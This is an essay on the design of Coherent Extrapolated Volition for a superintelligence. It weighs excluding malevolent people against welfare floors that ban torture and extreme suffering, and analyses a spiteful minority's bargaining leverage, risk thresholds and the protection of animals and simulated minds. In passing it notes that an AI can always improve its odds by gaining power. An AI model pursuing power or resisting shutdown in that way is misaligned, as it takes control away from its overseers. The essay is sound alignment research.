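1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out their CEV. It deletes any worry that people's extrapolated selves have about the coming check. Otherwise they might adjust their wishes to pass it, and the check would help to shape the future when it is only supposed to approve or block it.
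2. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and this group's CEV votes yes or no on everyone's CEV. It can't make changes. The AI also removes any thought that the fallback might suit the contributors better, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
3. If they vote no, the AI starts again with all living humans, but discards every decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's extrapolated wishes nor care about their welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback in the same way. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and its builders think again.

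The article describes the fallback as removing "weighted portions" of people's decision processes. If nine tenths of a person's extrapolated decision-making took other people into account, the person would presumably keep nine tenths of their influence. They would lose all of it only if no part took other people into account.

The article has no method for dividing a person into parts. A part could be one of a person's motives, such as Ann's hatred of Ben, or one of several ways she might turn out after reflection. On the first reading, the fallback would remove only her hatred. On the second, it would remove the versions of Ann who don't care about others, along with everything else those versions want.

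### How the process would treat Ann

Yudkowsky designed the process for a selfish majority, and it may do little about a spiteful minority, because the filter operates only after the contributors have voted no. Suppose that under everyone's CEV, billions of people would have wonderful lives and Ben would be in pain one day a week. The contributors can't correct that one item, and they might decide that the future as a whole isn't too horrible to allow. The AI would then carry it out, including Ben's pain.

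Even if they voted no, the filter might not remove Ann. It discards decision processes that have no concern for others, and Ann cares about her children and her town. With unchecked power, she might look after nearly everyone but torment one man. She would still pass if the AI judged her as a whole. If Habryka is right to doubt that anyone lacks concern for *all* other people, everyone would pass when judged this way.

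The filter seems better suited to the ruler whom Thane Ruthenis described in a comment on Habryka's essay. He would put most of the universe's resources into storage to prolong his own life, and keep a small circle of people who lived and died at his whim. Unlike Ann, he may not wish to hurt anyone in particular, but he gives no weight to what the others want.

The designers could make the filter stricter and discard any part of a person that would disregard even one person's welfare. But this might discard part of nearly everyone, since most people would ignore someone's welfare if they could. The designers could also discard any part that would act without consulting others, even a well-meaning part that would cure every disease tomorrow.

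The test also judges people by what they would do with absolute power, which is strange because CEV gives nobody absolute power. Another commenter on Habryka's essay pointed out that someone in control of a superintelligence would become a kind of god. A zealot who had lost his faith might then feel entitled to send people to hell himself. The same man might never consider tormenting anyone as one voter among eight billion, so the test would remove part of him for something he will never have the chance to do. Supporters of the test could answer that his wish to send people to hell would still influence the outcome through bargaining.

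The process also never removes the uncaring parts of the contributors' own decision-making before they vote, and the contributors may not be a typical group. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent traits might be overrepresented among business and political leaders, the sort of people likely to pay for a superintelligence or get it approved. Arbital suggests several ways to weigh contributions, including one based on how much a person did compared with how much they could have done. This weighting might stop a billionaire from outvoting everyone else, but it doesn't test whether he cares about others.

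### Whether the people who lose influence could complain

Yudkowsky wanted the fallback to have an element of poetic justice. It removes the parts of people that would act unilaterally, without caring about others, if they had the power. If acting that way is acceptable, the builders may unilaterally remove those parts, and if it isn't, those parts shouldn't run the world anyway.

The Arbital article imagines that Alice, who contributed nothing to the project, demands that the builders be altruistic and include the part of her that would turn on them if it could. They reply that they will try it her way first, since the process begins with everyone's unfiltered CEV, but that if the result is terrible, she can't consistently rebuke them for using the fallback. Similarly, fairness doesn't oblige the builders to run the fallback if they would hate the result and regret ever having built the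 machine.

This is a good answer to someone who believes that the strong may do as they like, because the builders are now the strong. It doesn't work on Dennis, a man in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay who thinks that he personally ought to own the world, because he claims the right to ignore others only for himself, not for everyone with power. To answer him, the builders need another principle, and Yudkowsky has one. He deletes people's own names from any advice they give him and listens to what is left, which in Dennis's case is only that somebody should own the world.

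A person who admits to being corruptible has a better complaint than Dennis. She could say, "I would probably abuse absolute power, and so would most people. That is why nobody should have it. I'm asking for the same small share as everyone else." Her position is consistent, and the builders have mistaken a prediction about her behaviour for a principle she holds. They might still be right to remove that part of her, but they would have to justify it by the danger to Ben, not by her supposed hypocrisy.

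The poetic justice argument also applies only to the parts that would ignore others. Ann's hopes for her children don't involve trampling on anyone, so the argument can at most support Yudkowsky's fallback, not removing Ann entirely.

### The case for including everyone

Yudkowsky's main argument for including everyone is that programmers are ordinary people with no special right to decide humanity's future, and they should try not to be jerks about it. Arbital applies this to people who couldn't resist being excluded. It would be worse to ignore the wishes of a living child or an uncontacted tribe than those of the dead, because the living will have to live in the future the AI creates.

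Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI before it exists. In the 2004 essay, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. He asked what advice he would give them, and then took that advice himself. They would never accept a rule that left out Muslims, and he would never accept one that included only Muslims, but both sides could accept a rule that included everyone.

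A rule to exclude malevolent people fails this test, even though both sides might agree to it in the abstract. The programmers in the story consider themselves nice and believe that the wicked people live in the United States. They would apply the rule sincerely and exclude most of the people Yudkowsky knows.

The essay also makes a technical argument. A programmer who adjusted the AI to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred would be relying on their own judgment that compassion is good and hatred is bad. But CEV would already take that judgment into account, as part of people's wish to be better than they are. Correcting the starting point by hand would replace a wiser version of the judgment with a cruder one, and might rule out something that made more sense than the programmer realised.

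Yudkowsky thought the programmers could reject the result, though like the Last Judge they could only stop the AI, not steer it. He would allow them perhaps three tries in total and would call any more gerrymandering. One idea he had for a later try was to extrapolate an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people "in the 99% niceness bracket". That comes close to exclusion, but he would consider it only if including everyone had already failed.

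*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on LessWrong, would instead start with a small group of admirable people. It suggests Nobel Prize winners, excluding Peace Prize winners. Scanning a few hundred brains would be far easier than scanning billions, and the post describes disenfranchisement as negligible compared with the joy and suffering at stake. In response to the al-Qaeda story, the writer says he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to include all of humanity, but trusts his own judgment that Nobel Prize winners would be better still.

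It might be reasonable for a builder to trust his own judgment if he were the only person who could build the AI. But al-Qaeda's programmers would trust theirs just as much, so that trust can't settle a dispute between rival builders. One commenter also doubted that great scientists are especially good people, and noted that extrapolation would already make everyone else smarter. Others considered basing the AI's values on the Pope and the Dalai Lama, a random sample of humanity, or volunteers who had passed a test to weed out sociopaths.

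A random sample wouldn't keep malevolent people out unless it were tiny. If 1 percent of people are malevolent, a random group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one. For a group of 100, the chance is about 63 percent, and for 1,000 it is nearly certain. Asking for volunteers would again require a reliable test for malevolence, and might attract malevolent people.

The strongest reply to universal inclusion is that "everyone" is also a boundary someone chose. It leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". A reader commenting on the Arbital article imagined five people who would each weigh people's wishes differently. One wanted equal weight for every living person, a rich one wanted to weigh people by their current influence, and a woman with many children wanted to count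 future generations. The reader didn't think any of these was the obvious choice.

The same reader questioned whether equal weight would prevent a fight. Researchers, investors and regulators now have much influence over AI, and they would lose almost all of it if each counted as one person in eight billion. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would give each person enough influence to make rebellion pointless. On that view, equal weight is one moral position among several and no more neutral than the others.

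This shows that including everyone isn't neutral, but some boundaries can still be better than others. People with very different views can usually agree on whether someone is alive, and can check birth records or a body if they don't, but they may never agree on whether he is malevolent. A rule based on being alive can be arbitrary and still leave much less room for argument and abuse than one based on malevolence.

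### Who would decide, and whom they would call malevolent

If people did the screening, whoever controlled it could easily remove their opponents. Althaus and Baumann warned that governments might use tests for malevolence to brand political opponents as psychopaths. In discussing genetic selection, they also feared that a regime might try to breed out rebellion and independence under the name of "antisocial tendencies". Screeners who used a similar definition could remove every dissident from the value base.

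Honest judges might do almost as badly. Althaus and Baumann write that people are too eager to see their political opponents as malevolent, which Habryka also thought, and tend to overlook their own side's misdeeds. People also trust the wrong leaders. Neville Chamberlain believed he could trust Hitler. Winston Churchill remarked on Chamberlain's mistake but said he didn't think he was making the same one with Stalin.

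A public vote wouldn't solve this. Most Russians still think highly of Stalin, and most Chinese people think highly of Mao, though Althaus and Baumann suspect that propaganda is partly responsible. If each country voted on its own citizens, some of the worst people might stay in the value base. If the whole world voted on everyone, a small and unpopular nation could lose its say because its neighbours called its people cruel.

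Leaving the decision to the AI would prevent officials from manipulating the results case by case, but someone would still have to write the definition of malevolence. Yudkowsky objected that letting programmers define kindness amounted to "taking over the world by proxy", and the objection applies equally to letting them define malevolence. They could limit the danger by settling the definition before anyone knew whom it would exclude, and by applying it to themselves. Even so, people would work out which of their enemies each proposed definition would exclude.

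People who expected the definition of malevolence to exclude them would react most strongly. A ruler with an army who thought the AI would give his wishes no weight would have good reason to sabotage the project or race to build his own AI. If the builders kept the definition secret to avoid provoking him, everyone else would have to trust them with one that only they could see.

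## Keeping everyone in and forbidding certain outcomes

Every version of exclusion requires a way to identify malevolent people. A protective floor doesn't require this because it forbids outcomes, regardless of who wants them. If the floor forbids agony, it protects Ben whether Ann, a zealot or most of humanity wants him to suffer it. But the designers have to define the forbidden outcomes, which is also difficult. Even for a ban on torture, they have to decide how to treat consent and risk, and whether to include animals such as cows.

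### How a floor works

For each option *x* open to the AI, let *A*(*x*) measure how well it satisfies the wishes of everyone in the value base, taken together. Let *w*(*x*, *i*) measure how well a being *i* would fare under that option, and let *f* be a fixed level of welfare. An AI with a floor should

choose the *x* with the highest *A*(*x*), out of those options where *w*(*x*, *i*) ≥ *f* for every protected being *i*.

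The wishes in *A* come only from the value base, but the list of protected beings can be longer. A cow could be on that list without having any say in the AI's goals.

The definition doesn't guarantee that a permitted option exists. Many people are in severe pain today, and even a superintelligence couldn't relieve them all in its first second. The designers therefore need a rule for cases where every option leaves someone below the floor, perhaps that the AI should lift as many people above it as it can, as fast as it can. A floor against suffering also has to protect people's lives, because otherwise an AI could keep Ben above it by killing him painlessly.

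A floor would protect Ben however many people would enjoy his agony, while a heavy weight on suffering could still be outweighed. Say the AI counts Ben's agony as 100 units of harm and multiplies harm by 1,000, for a penalty of 100,000. If eight billion people would each get a hundredth of a unit of pleasure from watching, their pleasure comes to 80 million units, which outweighs the penalty, so Ben suffers. A larger multiplier only raises the amount of pleasure needed to outweigh his agony. A floor gives Ben's protection what philosophers call lexical priority over the crowd's pleasure. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) defines a reason as having lexical priority over some good if it takes precedence over any quantity of that good.

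The floor forbids letting one person fall just below it, even when that is the only way to lift a million people out of misery just above it. Designers who dislike that result have a reason to set the floor very low, where hardly anyone would want to make such a trade.

Floors also differ from rules about an AI's own conduct. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models contains a short list of "hard constraints". Claude must never help to make weapons capable of mass casualties, for example, or help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power. But the constraints don't require Claude to prevent other people from doing these things, and it can always obey them all by refusing to act. An AI can breach a floor by doing nothing. If Ann tortures Ben and the AI doesn't intervene, it has obeyed a rule against torturing people but breached a floor against torture.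 Ben is safer with the floor, but an AI that had to enforce it everywhere would need to know what people were doing even in private.

Another way to protect Ben is a personal veto, which would let each person block any option they object to. Ben would presumably block his own torture. But a baby or a cow can't use a veto, and Ben might be talked out of using his. People can also object to things that have nothing to do with their own lives, so Ann could veto every future in which Ben is happy.

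### Requiring that nobody be worse off

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a restriction much like a universal veto. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023), he argued that plans for a very powerful AI should come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. He wanted plans to meet this standard both by people's own judgment and by an impersonal measure of well-being.

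To choose among such plans, davidad would use the Nash bargaining solution with a random dictator as the baseline. He later explained that the person drawn could pick only from options that leave nobody worse off than if no superintelligence existed. Ann would therefore have less power over Ben than in the earlier lottery. She couldn't pick his agony, because that would leave him worse off than if the AI didn't exist.

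Cederborg, who had raised the objection to the lottery, agreed that this would rule out hurting heretics, but argued that it would rule out everything else as well. Two of his characters, Gregg and Jeff, believe that a powerful AI has a sacred duty to punish heretics, and each considers the other a heretic. Heretics would also go unpunished in a world without the AI, but both men think an AI that could punish them but doesn't is immoral, and worse than having no AI.

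| What the AI does | Gregg's view, compared with no AI | Jeff's view, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes neither | Worse, because Jeff escapes | Worse, because Gregg escapes |
| Punishes only Jeff | Better | Worse |
| Punishes only Gregg | Worse | Better |
| Punishes both | Worse | Worse |

Every row makes at least one of the two zealots worse off by his own standards, so no option is left, and everyone else loses whatever the AI could have done for them. Cederborg later pointed out that one zealot is enough, as long as someone he wants to punish would mind being punished.

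A commenter replied that zealots and heretics already trade with each other, so there should be deals that both prefer to no deal. In his example, a machine can make twenty cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who likes cake but resents every cake a heretic eats. If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic's enjoyment outweighs his resentment, and everybody gains. This works for a zealot who will accept compensation, but Cederborg's zealot won't, because he considers the AI immoral for a single omission, much as people may condemn a man who watched a terrible crime and didn't call the police, whatever else he did in his life. Extrapolation might change the minds of most such zealots, but the restriction fails if even one in a population of eight billion is unmoved.

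A floor defined by welfare avoids this problem. Whether Gregg is above the floor depends on how his own life goes, and Jeff's comfort doesn't put Gregg in agony, however wrong Gregg thinks it is. Each person's protection concerns only that person, so the AI can protect everyone at once. If Gregg is so furious that he suffers, the floor only requires the AI to relieve his suffering, which it can do without hurting Jeff.

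The welfare half of davidad's standard escapes the objection in the same way. The other half, "by their own lights", rules out every option. Because he wrote "as close as possible", his AI might choose the plan that comes closest when none meets the standard. But to decide which plan comes closest, it would have to weigh Gregg's outrage against Jeff's pain, which is the kind of trade-off the restriction was supposed to prevent.

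Even if davidad dropped the requirement that people be better off by their own standards, his restriction would still differ from a floor, because it compares each person with how they would have fared without the AI. A slave owner would have to end up at least as well off as he would have been without it. A prisoner who would have been tortured anyway could be left in his cell, as long as his treatment didn't get worse. A floor would allow the slave owner to end up worse off and would require the prisoner's release.

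### Torture and consent

The usual legal definition of torture is in Article 1 of the 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture. It covers severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as getting information, punishing, intimidating or discriminating. A public official must inflict it, order it, or at least consent to or acquiesce in it. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful sanctions.

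Ann's plan for Ben might not count as torture under the treaty. She is a private citizen, she wants no information from him, and she isn't punishing him for anything. The listed purposes are only examples, so a court might extend them to include cruelty for its own sake. It might also decide that an AI that ran the world and let Ann go ahead was an official who acquiesced. The exception for lawful sanctions is more dangerous. It makes sense in a treaty between states that all have prisons, but if an AI carried out humanity's wishes, a large enough group of zealots could make hell a lawful sanction.

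For a floor, the designers would do better to drop the convention's requirements that an official be involved and that the pain serve a purpose, along with its exception for lawful sanctions. Torture would then be any severe pain or suffering that someone deliberately inflicts on another. This broader definition raises the question of consent, which the convention doesn't mention. Few people would want a superintelligence to stop soldiers from volunteering for harsh training in resisting interrogation, or to stop people from asking their partners to hurt them.

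But if consent always lifts the ban, the bargaining problem returns. Under the lottery baseline, Ben's delegate consented, in a sense, to an even chance of pain one day a week, because Ann's delegate could threaten something worse. Ben might also sincerely agree to be hurt in exchange for medical treatment for his daughter.

One solution is to count consent only if the person gives it themselves, gets nothing from the torturer in return and can stop the pain at any moment. The soldier and the masochist pass this test, as long as there is a signal that ends the session. Ben fails it in both cases. So does a man who feels so guilty about an old crime that he asks to be locked in a room and hurt for a year, whatever he says later. The floor would forbid this, and he could fairly call that paternalistic. But an exception for him would also have to cover anyone whom a tormentor had persuaded to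 feel the same way.

### Coercion and restraining a torturer

Coercion is using force or threats of harm to make people do something or to stop them from doing it. Some philosophers treat the ban on it as absolute. Huemer cites Robert Nozick, who seems to have held that violating a person's rights against coercion is always wrong.

A floor can't forbid both torture and coercion in this simple sense. If Ann is about to torture Ben and won't listen to reason, the AI must either use force on her or let her go ahead. Both options breach the floor, so the AI has no permitted action.

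The designers could rank the ban on torture above the ban on coercion. The AI could then use as much force as it needs to stop Ann, but no more. The designers would also need to rank coercion against other serious harms, because stopping a murderer or isolating someone with a deadly infection can involve force too.

Alternatively, the designers could define coercion so that stopping Ann doesn't count. Carlsmith's idea of meddling suggests a way to do this. Ben's body is properly his, so Ann has no claim to do as she likes with it, and keeping her away takes nothing that belongs to her. Most people would agree about bodies. But the designers would also have to decide what belongs to whom in the case of land, children and taxes, questions people have fought wars over, and this would turn a short ban on coercion into a whole theory of rights.

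A superintelligence might often avoid the conflict. The police threaten people with prison partly because they can't be everywhere, but an AI could keep Ann from ever reaching Ben without threatening or touching her. Locking a door isn't normally coercion, but locking enough doors would imprison Ann, so the designers would still have to say how far the AI may restrict her movements.

Manipulation is even harder to define than force. In the discussion of davidad's post, a commenter worried about AI systems that drive everyone effectively insane with persuasive messages. To forbid this, the designers would need to distinguish arguments that correct people's views from arguments that corrupt them, and the commenter doubted that anyone could do so without first specifying human values or solving deep philosophical problems. In reply, davidad proposed letting the AI submit only technical arguments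 that a plan meets a specification, never arguments about what people should value. That limits what the AI says to its designers, but it doesn't define manipulation well enough for a floor that also covers what people do to each other.

It therefore seems wiser for the floor to forbid only a few clear forms of coercion, such as slavery, than to forbid coercion in general. Ann's delegate might find a form of coercion to ask for that the floor still allows, but a floor that forbids all coercion would also protect Ann from the people trying to stop her.

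### Extreme suffering and willing ordeals

A floor against extreme suffering applies regardless of who causes the suffering or why. It covers Ben's agony, but also suffering from a burn, a cancer or a famine. Deciding what counts as extreme is difficult. One possible definition is pain so bad that the person would accept almost anything to make it stop at once.

Doctors usually measure pain by asking patients for a number from 0 to 10, but one patient's 8 may be another's 5, and babies and animals can't answer. An AI could look at what people choose instead, but choices can also mislead. In a 1993 experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds as the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Asked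 which trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, because they remembered it as less bad even though it involved more pain.

An AI that measured suffering by what people would choose again might replace a short agony with a longer one that ends gently, so the floor should apply to what people feel at each moment. It also needs a minimum duration, because otherwise two seconds of terrible pain from a stubbed toe could rule out an entire future.

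Some people choose to suffer. A woman may refuse pain relief in childbirth, and a climber may push on to the summit with frozen fingers. If the floor depends on whether the person would take a way out at that moment, both are above it for as long as they want to go on. If it depended only on how much they hurt, the AI would have to try to relieve the woman's pain and rescue the climber.

The hard case is a person who decides in advance. The woman might say, "Don't give me anything, even if I beg." When she begs, she is below the level as defined above, but she has already asked the AI to ignore her begging. People disagree about which of her wishes should count, and doctors face the same problem today. A floor that always follows a person's current wish would sometimes spoil things that people value highly. But a torture victim also begs, and his torturer may also have a statement the victim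 signed. Because the floor exists for cases like his, it seems better to follow the wish of the person who is in pain now.

### Absolute bans and small risks

So far, we have assumed that the AI knows exactly what would follow from each option. In reality it would be uncertain, and almost anything it did would carry some chance that someone gets tortured. If even the smallest chance breaches the floor, then every option breaches it, including switching itself off.

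Moral philosophers found this problem in theories that contain absolute rules. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) considered a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody is certain whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, shooting him would break an absolute rule against killing the innocent.

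Huemer lists three ways to treat such a risk:

- Any chance of breaking the rule makes an act wrong. Then a court could never punish anyone, since it can never be quite certain that the defendant is guilty.
- Only certainty counts. Then the rule almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
- The rule applies above some threshold. Then two acts can each be fine and still be wrong together.

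A simple example reproduces the last result. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and an AI is considering two unrelated projects, each with a 0.9 percent chance of leading to torture. The floor permits either project alone but forbids the pair, because the chance that at least one leads to torture is about 1.8 percent. The floor would also permit each of a thousand unrelated decisions with a 0.1 percent risk, but an AI that made all of them would have about a 63 percent chance of causing torture at least once.

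Some defenders of thresholds reply that risks to different people shouldn't be added together. If a ban is meant to protect individuals, it should depend on what each person could object to, and a risk to Carol doesn't strengthen Ben's objection to a risk to himself. On this view, the floor should limit each person's lifetime chance of being tortured. The two projects are then compatible if they endanger different people. But if the limit is one in a million for each of eight billion people, the AI could comply and the expected number of victims could still be up to 8,000.

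Any threshold also looks arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why an act should be fine at a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise and forbidden at 28 percent. He thinks a threshold of one half has a deeper justification. In his example, he has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun and that breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that he promised is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to meet any standard he sets, and more likely to meet some, so he has no good reason to choose the game.

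The argument gives a threshold of 50 percent in the simplest cases, which is little comfort to Ben. It rules out options at or above that threshold but doesn't show that those just below it are acceptable. It also compares the risky option with one that is certain to break no rule, and an AI responsible for eight billion people may never have such an option.

Ordinary decision theory doesn't solve the problem either. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and the obvious way to make torture worse than any number of lesser harms is to give it a value of minus infinity. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would cure a fatal disease but have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If the patient's death has a value of minus infinity, all three drugs come out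 equally bad, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite, yet the third is clearly the right choice.

Smith would give each outcome several separate values, so that deaths and headaches never go on the same scale, and would let people ignore negligible risks. Both ideas come from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. Smith adds that whether a risk is negligible should depend on how abnormal the outcome would be, not how probable it is. A floor using this test would distinguish a freak accident from harm that follows in the normal course of events, such as what Ann does to Ben if the AI leaves them alone together. But someone would still have to decide what is normal in a world run by a superintelligence.

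There is also a practical reason to let the AI ignore very small risks. davidad pointed out that an AI can always make a good outcome more likely by gaining power. An AI that had to minimise the chance of torture before considering anything else could always install another camera or lock another door, so it would never get to people's other wishes. davidad suggested capping the AI's score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98 percent. He had bounded tasks in mind, and a 98 percent chance of avoiding torture would be alarmingly low, but a floor could use a higher cap. Once the risk was low enough, the AI would gain nothing by lowering it further and would turn to what people want.

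With a threshold, the floor is no longer absolute, but it still differs from a heavy weight on suffering. A weight lets the AI accept more and more risk to Ben as other people's gains grow, whereas a threshold caps that risk however large the gains are. The designers have to choose the threshold, and they can't derive it from the ban itself.

### Animals and newly created minds

The value base of CEV contains only living humans, but an AI guided by it would affect many other beings. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes several ways this could go badly. The AI might fill other planets with wild animals because people love nature. It might run detailed simulations of human history that contain minds able to suffer, or use subprograms that can suffer without anyone noticing. It might also let people create suffering minds for entertainment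 or to satisfy sadistic wishes, in which case Ann could have someone just like Ben created and wouldn't need Ben himself.

Yudkowsky answers that people in the value base who care about animals would protect them. Moret thinks this trusts human goodwill too much. He compares it to a CEV based only on men, or only on the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Everyone else would do well only to the extent that the people included cared about them. People generally care most about those who are close and similar to them, and factory farming shows that they will harm animals for a small gain in taste.

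Cederborg gives an example that adds to this doubt. He supposes that davidad's restriction protects only two people, the zealot Bob and the altruist Dave, and that Bob considers half of humanity heretics. Bob will accept only plans that punish heretics. Dave just wants people to have good lives and will accept a plan he thinks raises the average quality of life. The plans acceptable to both make half of humanity much happier and the other half miserable, so Dave's altruism doesn't protect the people outside the restriction.

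Moret's remedy is to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings. Arbital's objection is that animals might have very strange wishes after extrapolation, such as becoming "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals. A floor avoids this danger because it can protect a cow from agony without anyone having to work out what a superintelligent cow would want.

Arbital also warns that treating mammals as morally important could be a mistake, and that building this into the starting design would make the mistake permanent. A floor that covers mammals carries the same risk. But protecting a being that can't suffer only wastes some effort and rules out a few options, while leaving out a being that can suffer may allow torment on an enormous scale.

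Protecting every animal from all extreme suffering would still be a huge undertaking, since owls catch mice and parasites eat caterpillars alive. An AI with such a floor would have to redesign or abolish nature before it could attend to anything else. A more modest arrangement would protect different groups from different harms. The ban on torture could cover everything that can suffer, since it requires only that nobody inflict severe pain on purpose. The ban on extreme suffering from any cause could start with people and perhaps the animals they keep.

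To protect created minds, the ban has to cover everyone who would exist under a given option, not just those alive when the AI starts. The AI would also have to judge which programs can suffer, and it might never be sure, so it would need another threshold for how likely it must be that a program can suffer before the floor protects it. With trillions of programs, thresholds of 1 percent and 10 percent could lead to very different futures.

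### Who sets the floor

Somebody has to choose which outcomes to forbid, where to set the floor, how much risk to accept and which beings to protect. Yudkowsky rejected a Bill of Rights in the starting design because he thought it would put the programmers' values in charge. The same objection applies to a floor, which is a short Bill of Rights.

His stock example is a superintelligence built by the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed it to seek glorious deaths in battle. A floor written in ancient Athens might have defined torture well but failed to protect slaves from it. The Athenians protected citizens from torture, but their courts normally accepted a slave's evidence only if it had been obtained under torture. People can also give absolute priority to the wrong thing. Huemer mentions Cardinal Newman, who thought that a single minor sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

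But the designers of a CEV with no floor still have to make such choices. Moret cites Seth Baum's argument that the designers of any such AI must settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, because the AI can't work these things out before it has goals. A floor adds to what they decide in advance, so it does impose some of their values. The case for accepting this is that people who agree on little else agree that nobody should be tortured. More than 170 states have joined the UN Convention against Torture, although some of them torture people anyway.

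Mistakes in a floor also do less damage than mistakes in an exclusion rule. A floor that is too broad takes the same few options from everyone, including the designers, while an exclusion rule that is too broad leaves millions of people with no say at all.

The designers could make the floor more legitimate by letting others write it. A yes/no check by the project's contributors might catch a disastrous floor, but nobody else would have a say. A vote of all humanity would give everyone a say, but it raises the question of whether people can later repeal the floor. If they can repeal it at any time, it no longer holds against their wishes, and if they never can, its mistakes are permanent. davidad's plan for AI systems in general includes a timer that shuts the system down after a fixed period, so that people can change course. A floor could also have a timer and lapse unless people renewed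 it, but Ben's protection would then depend on every renewal.

Some evidence on what people would choose comes from experiments about money. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked about 80 groups of five people, mostly students, in the United States, Canada and Poland to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. The participants didn't yet know whether they would be rich or poor, and they received real payments based on the principle they chose.

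| Principle | Share of groups that chose it |
|---|---|
| Highest average income, with a floor that nobody may fall below | About 78% |
| Highest average income, with no floor | About 12% |
| Highest average income, with a limit on the gap between rich and poor | About 9% |
| Highest possible income for the poorest | About 1% |

The winning principle has the same form as the floor defined above, which maximises a total subject to a minimum for each person. The groups also had to agree on the level of the minimum, and did. Almost no group put the worst off first, although the philosopher John Rawls had argued that people who didn't know their place in society would. The participants wanted protection from disaster and then as much as possible for everyone on average.

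These results give only limited support for a floor against torture. The stakes were a few dollars, the participants were mostly students, and the experimenters had drawn up the list of options. More importantly, nobody in the groups had any reason to want another member to be poor. Someone who cared only about their own money would vote for a floor, because they might need it themselves.

Ann would probably vote for one too if she didn't know whether she would turn out to be herself or Ben, but she does know. A zealot might refuse even without knowing who he would turn out to be, because he may sincerely believe that he would deserve the torment if he were the heretic.

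## How much a spiteful minority can obtain under each remedy

The negotiating baseline determines whether the other delegates can ignore a zealot who would vote against a floor, even though he is one person among billions. If they think he has even a small chance of getting his way, they will make concessions to prevent it, and the more horrible his wish, the more they will concede.

### The fanatics and the heretics

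Cederborg's thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone correctly and that each delegate represents its person perfectly, so any problem must come from the bargaining itself. The delegates hold a single vote on which AI to build next. Cederborg chose a single vote because a series of votes can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

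The bargaining then goes as follows:

1. A tiny number of fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. This isn't a bluff. They believe heretics deserve it.
2. Every delegate has to act as if a lottery among the votes will decide. A few votes for the maximum punishment therefore seem to carry a small chance of bringing it about, and the fanatics' delegates plan to cast them.
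3. The heretics' delegates believe in the same lottery, so their huge majority doesn't reassure them. They can only remove the danger by offering the fanatics something better than a small chance of the maximum punishment.
4. The fanatics would trade that small chance for a near certainty of a lesser punishment. Most heretics would also prefer the lesser punishment to the risk of the maximum one.
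5. Nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment. The AI counts the votes in the ordinary way, and the lesser punishment wins by a landslide.

A "lesser" outcome can still be monstrous. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a million billion new minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then spends a million billion years giving each mind the worst treatment that heretic can comprehend. The heretics' delegates would agree to this if the AI could think of something far worse.

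In this story, the fanatics are a danger only if they are willing to compromise. The lottery is imaginary, so fanatics who refused every deal would vote for the maximum punishment, lose overwhelmingly and get nothing.

Newberry and Ord, who see the pressure to make deals as an advantage, argue that a moral theory can't gain influence overall just by treating more decisions as high-stakes. The fanatics also gain nothing from the intensity of their own feelings, because their power comes from how badly everyone else wants to avoid what they would choose.

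### Yudkowsky's figures and a formula for leverage

Yudkowsky used numbers to restate the problem in his 2023 note on Arbital. He was concerned with what might be called spoilers, who sincerely want to reverse what other people want, or who want something else that happens to be about the worst possible thing for those people. The second group need not be spiteful, so a test for malevolence might miss some of them, such as a zealot who takes no pleasure in pain.

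In Yudkowsky's example, spoilers are 1 percent of the population and want to create hell for everyone but themselves. Compared with nothing at all, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. He concluded that if the delegates bargain from a lottery, the spoilers "can steal the entire future". He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see this, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

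The note has no general formula, but simple arithmetic gives one. Let the best future be worth 1 to everyone who isn't a spoiler, an empty future 0, and the worst future a spoiler would choose −*h*. Let *p* be the spoilers' share of the value base, and assume that the other people agree on what is best. If a lottery decides, they get 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −*h* with probability *p*. On average, the lottery is worth

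(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*h*) = 1 − *p*(1 + *h*)

to them. They would accept any deal at least as good as that. The most they would give up from the best future to avoid the lottery is the spoilers' leverage:

leverage = *p*(1 + *h*)

With Yudkowsky's figures, this is 0.01 × 101, or 1.01. The lottery is worth −0.01 to the others, slightly less than an empty future, so to avoid it they would hand over everything and accept a little harm as well.

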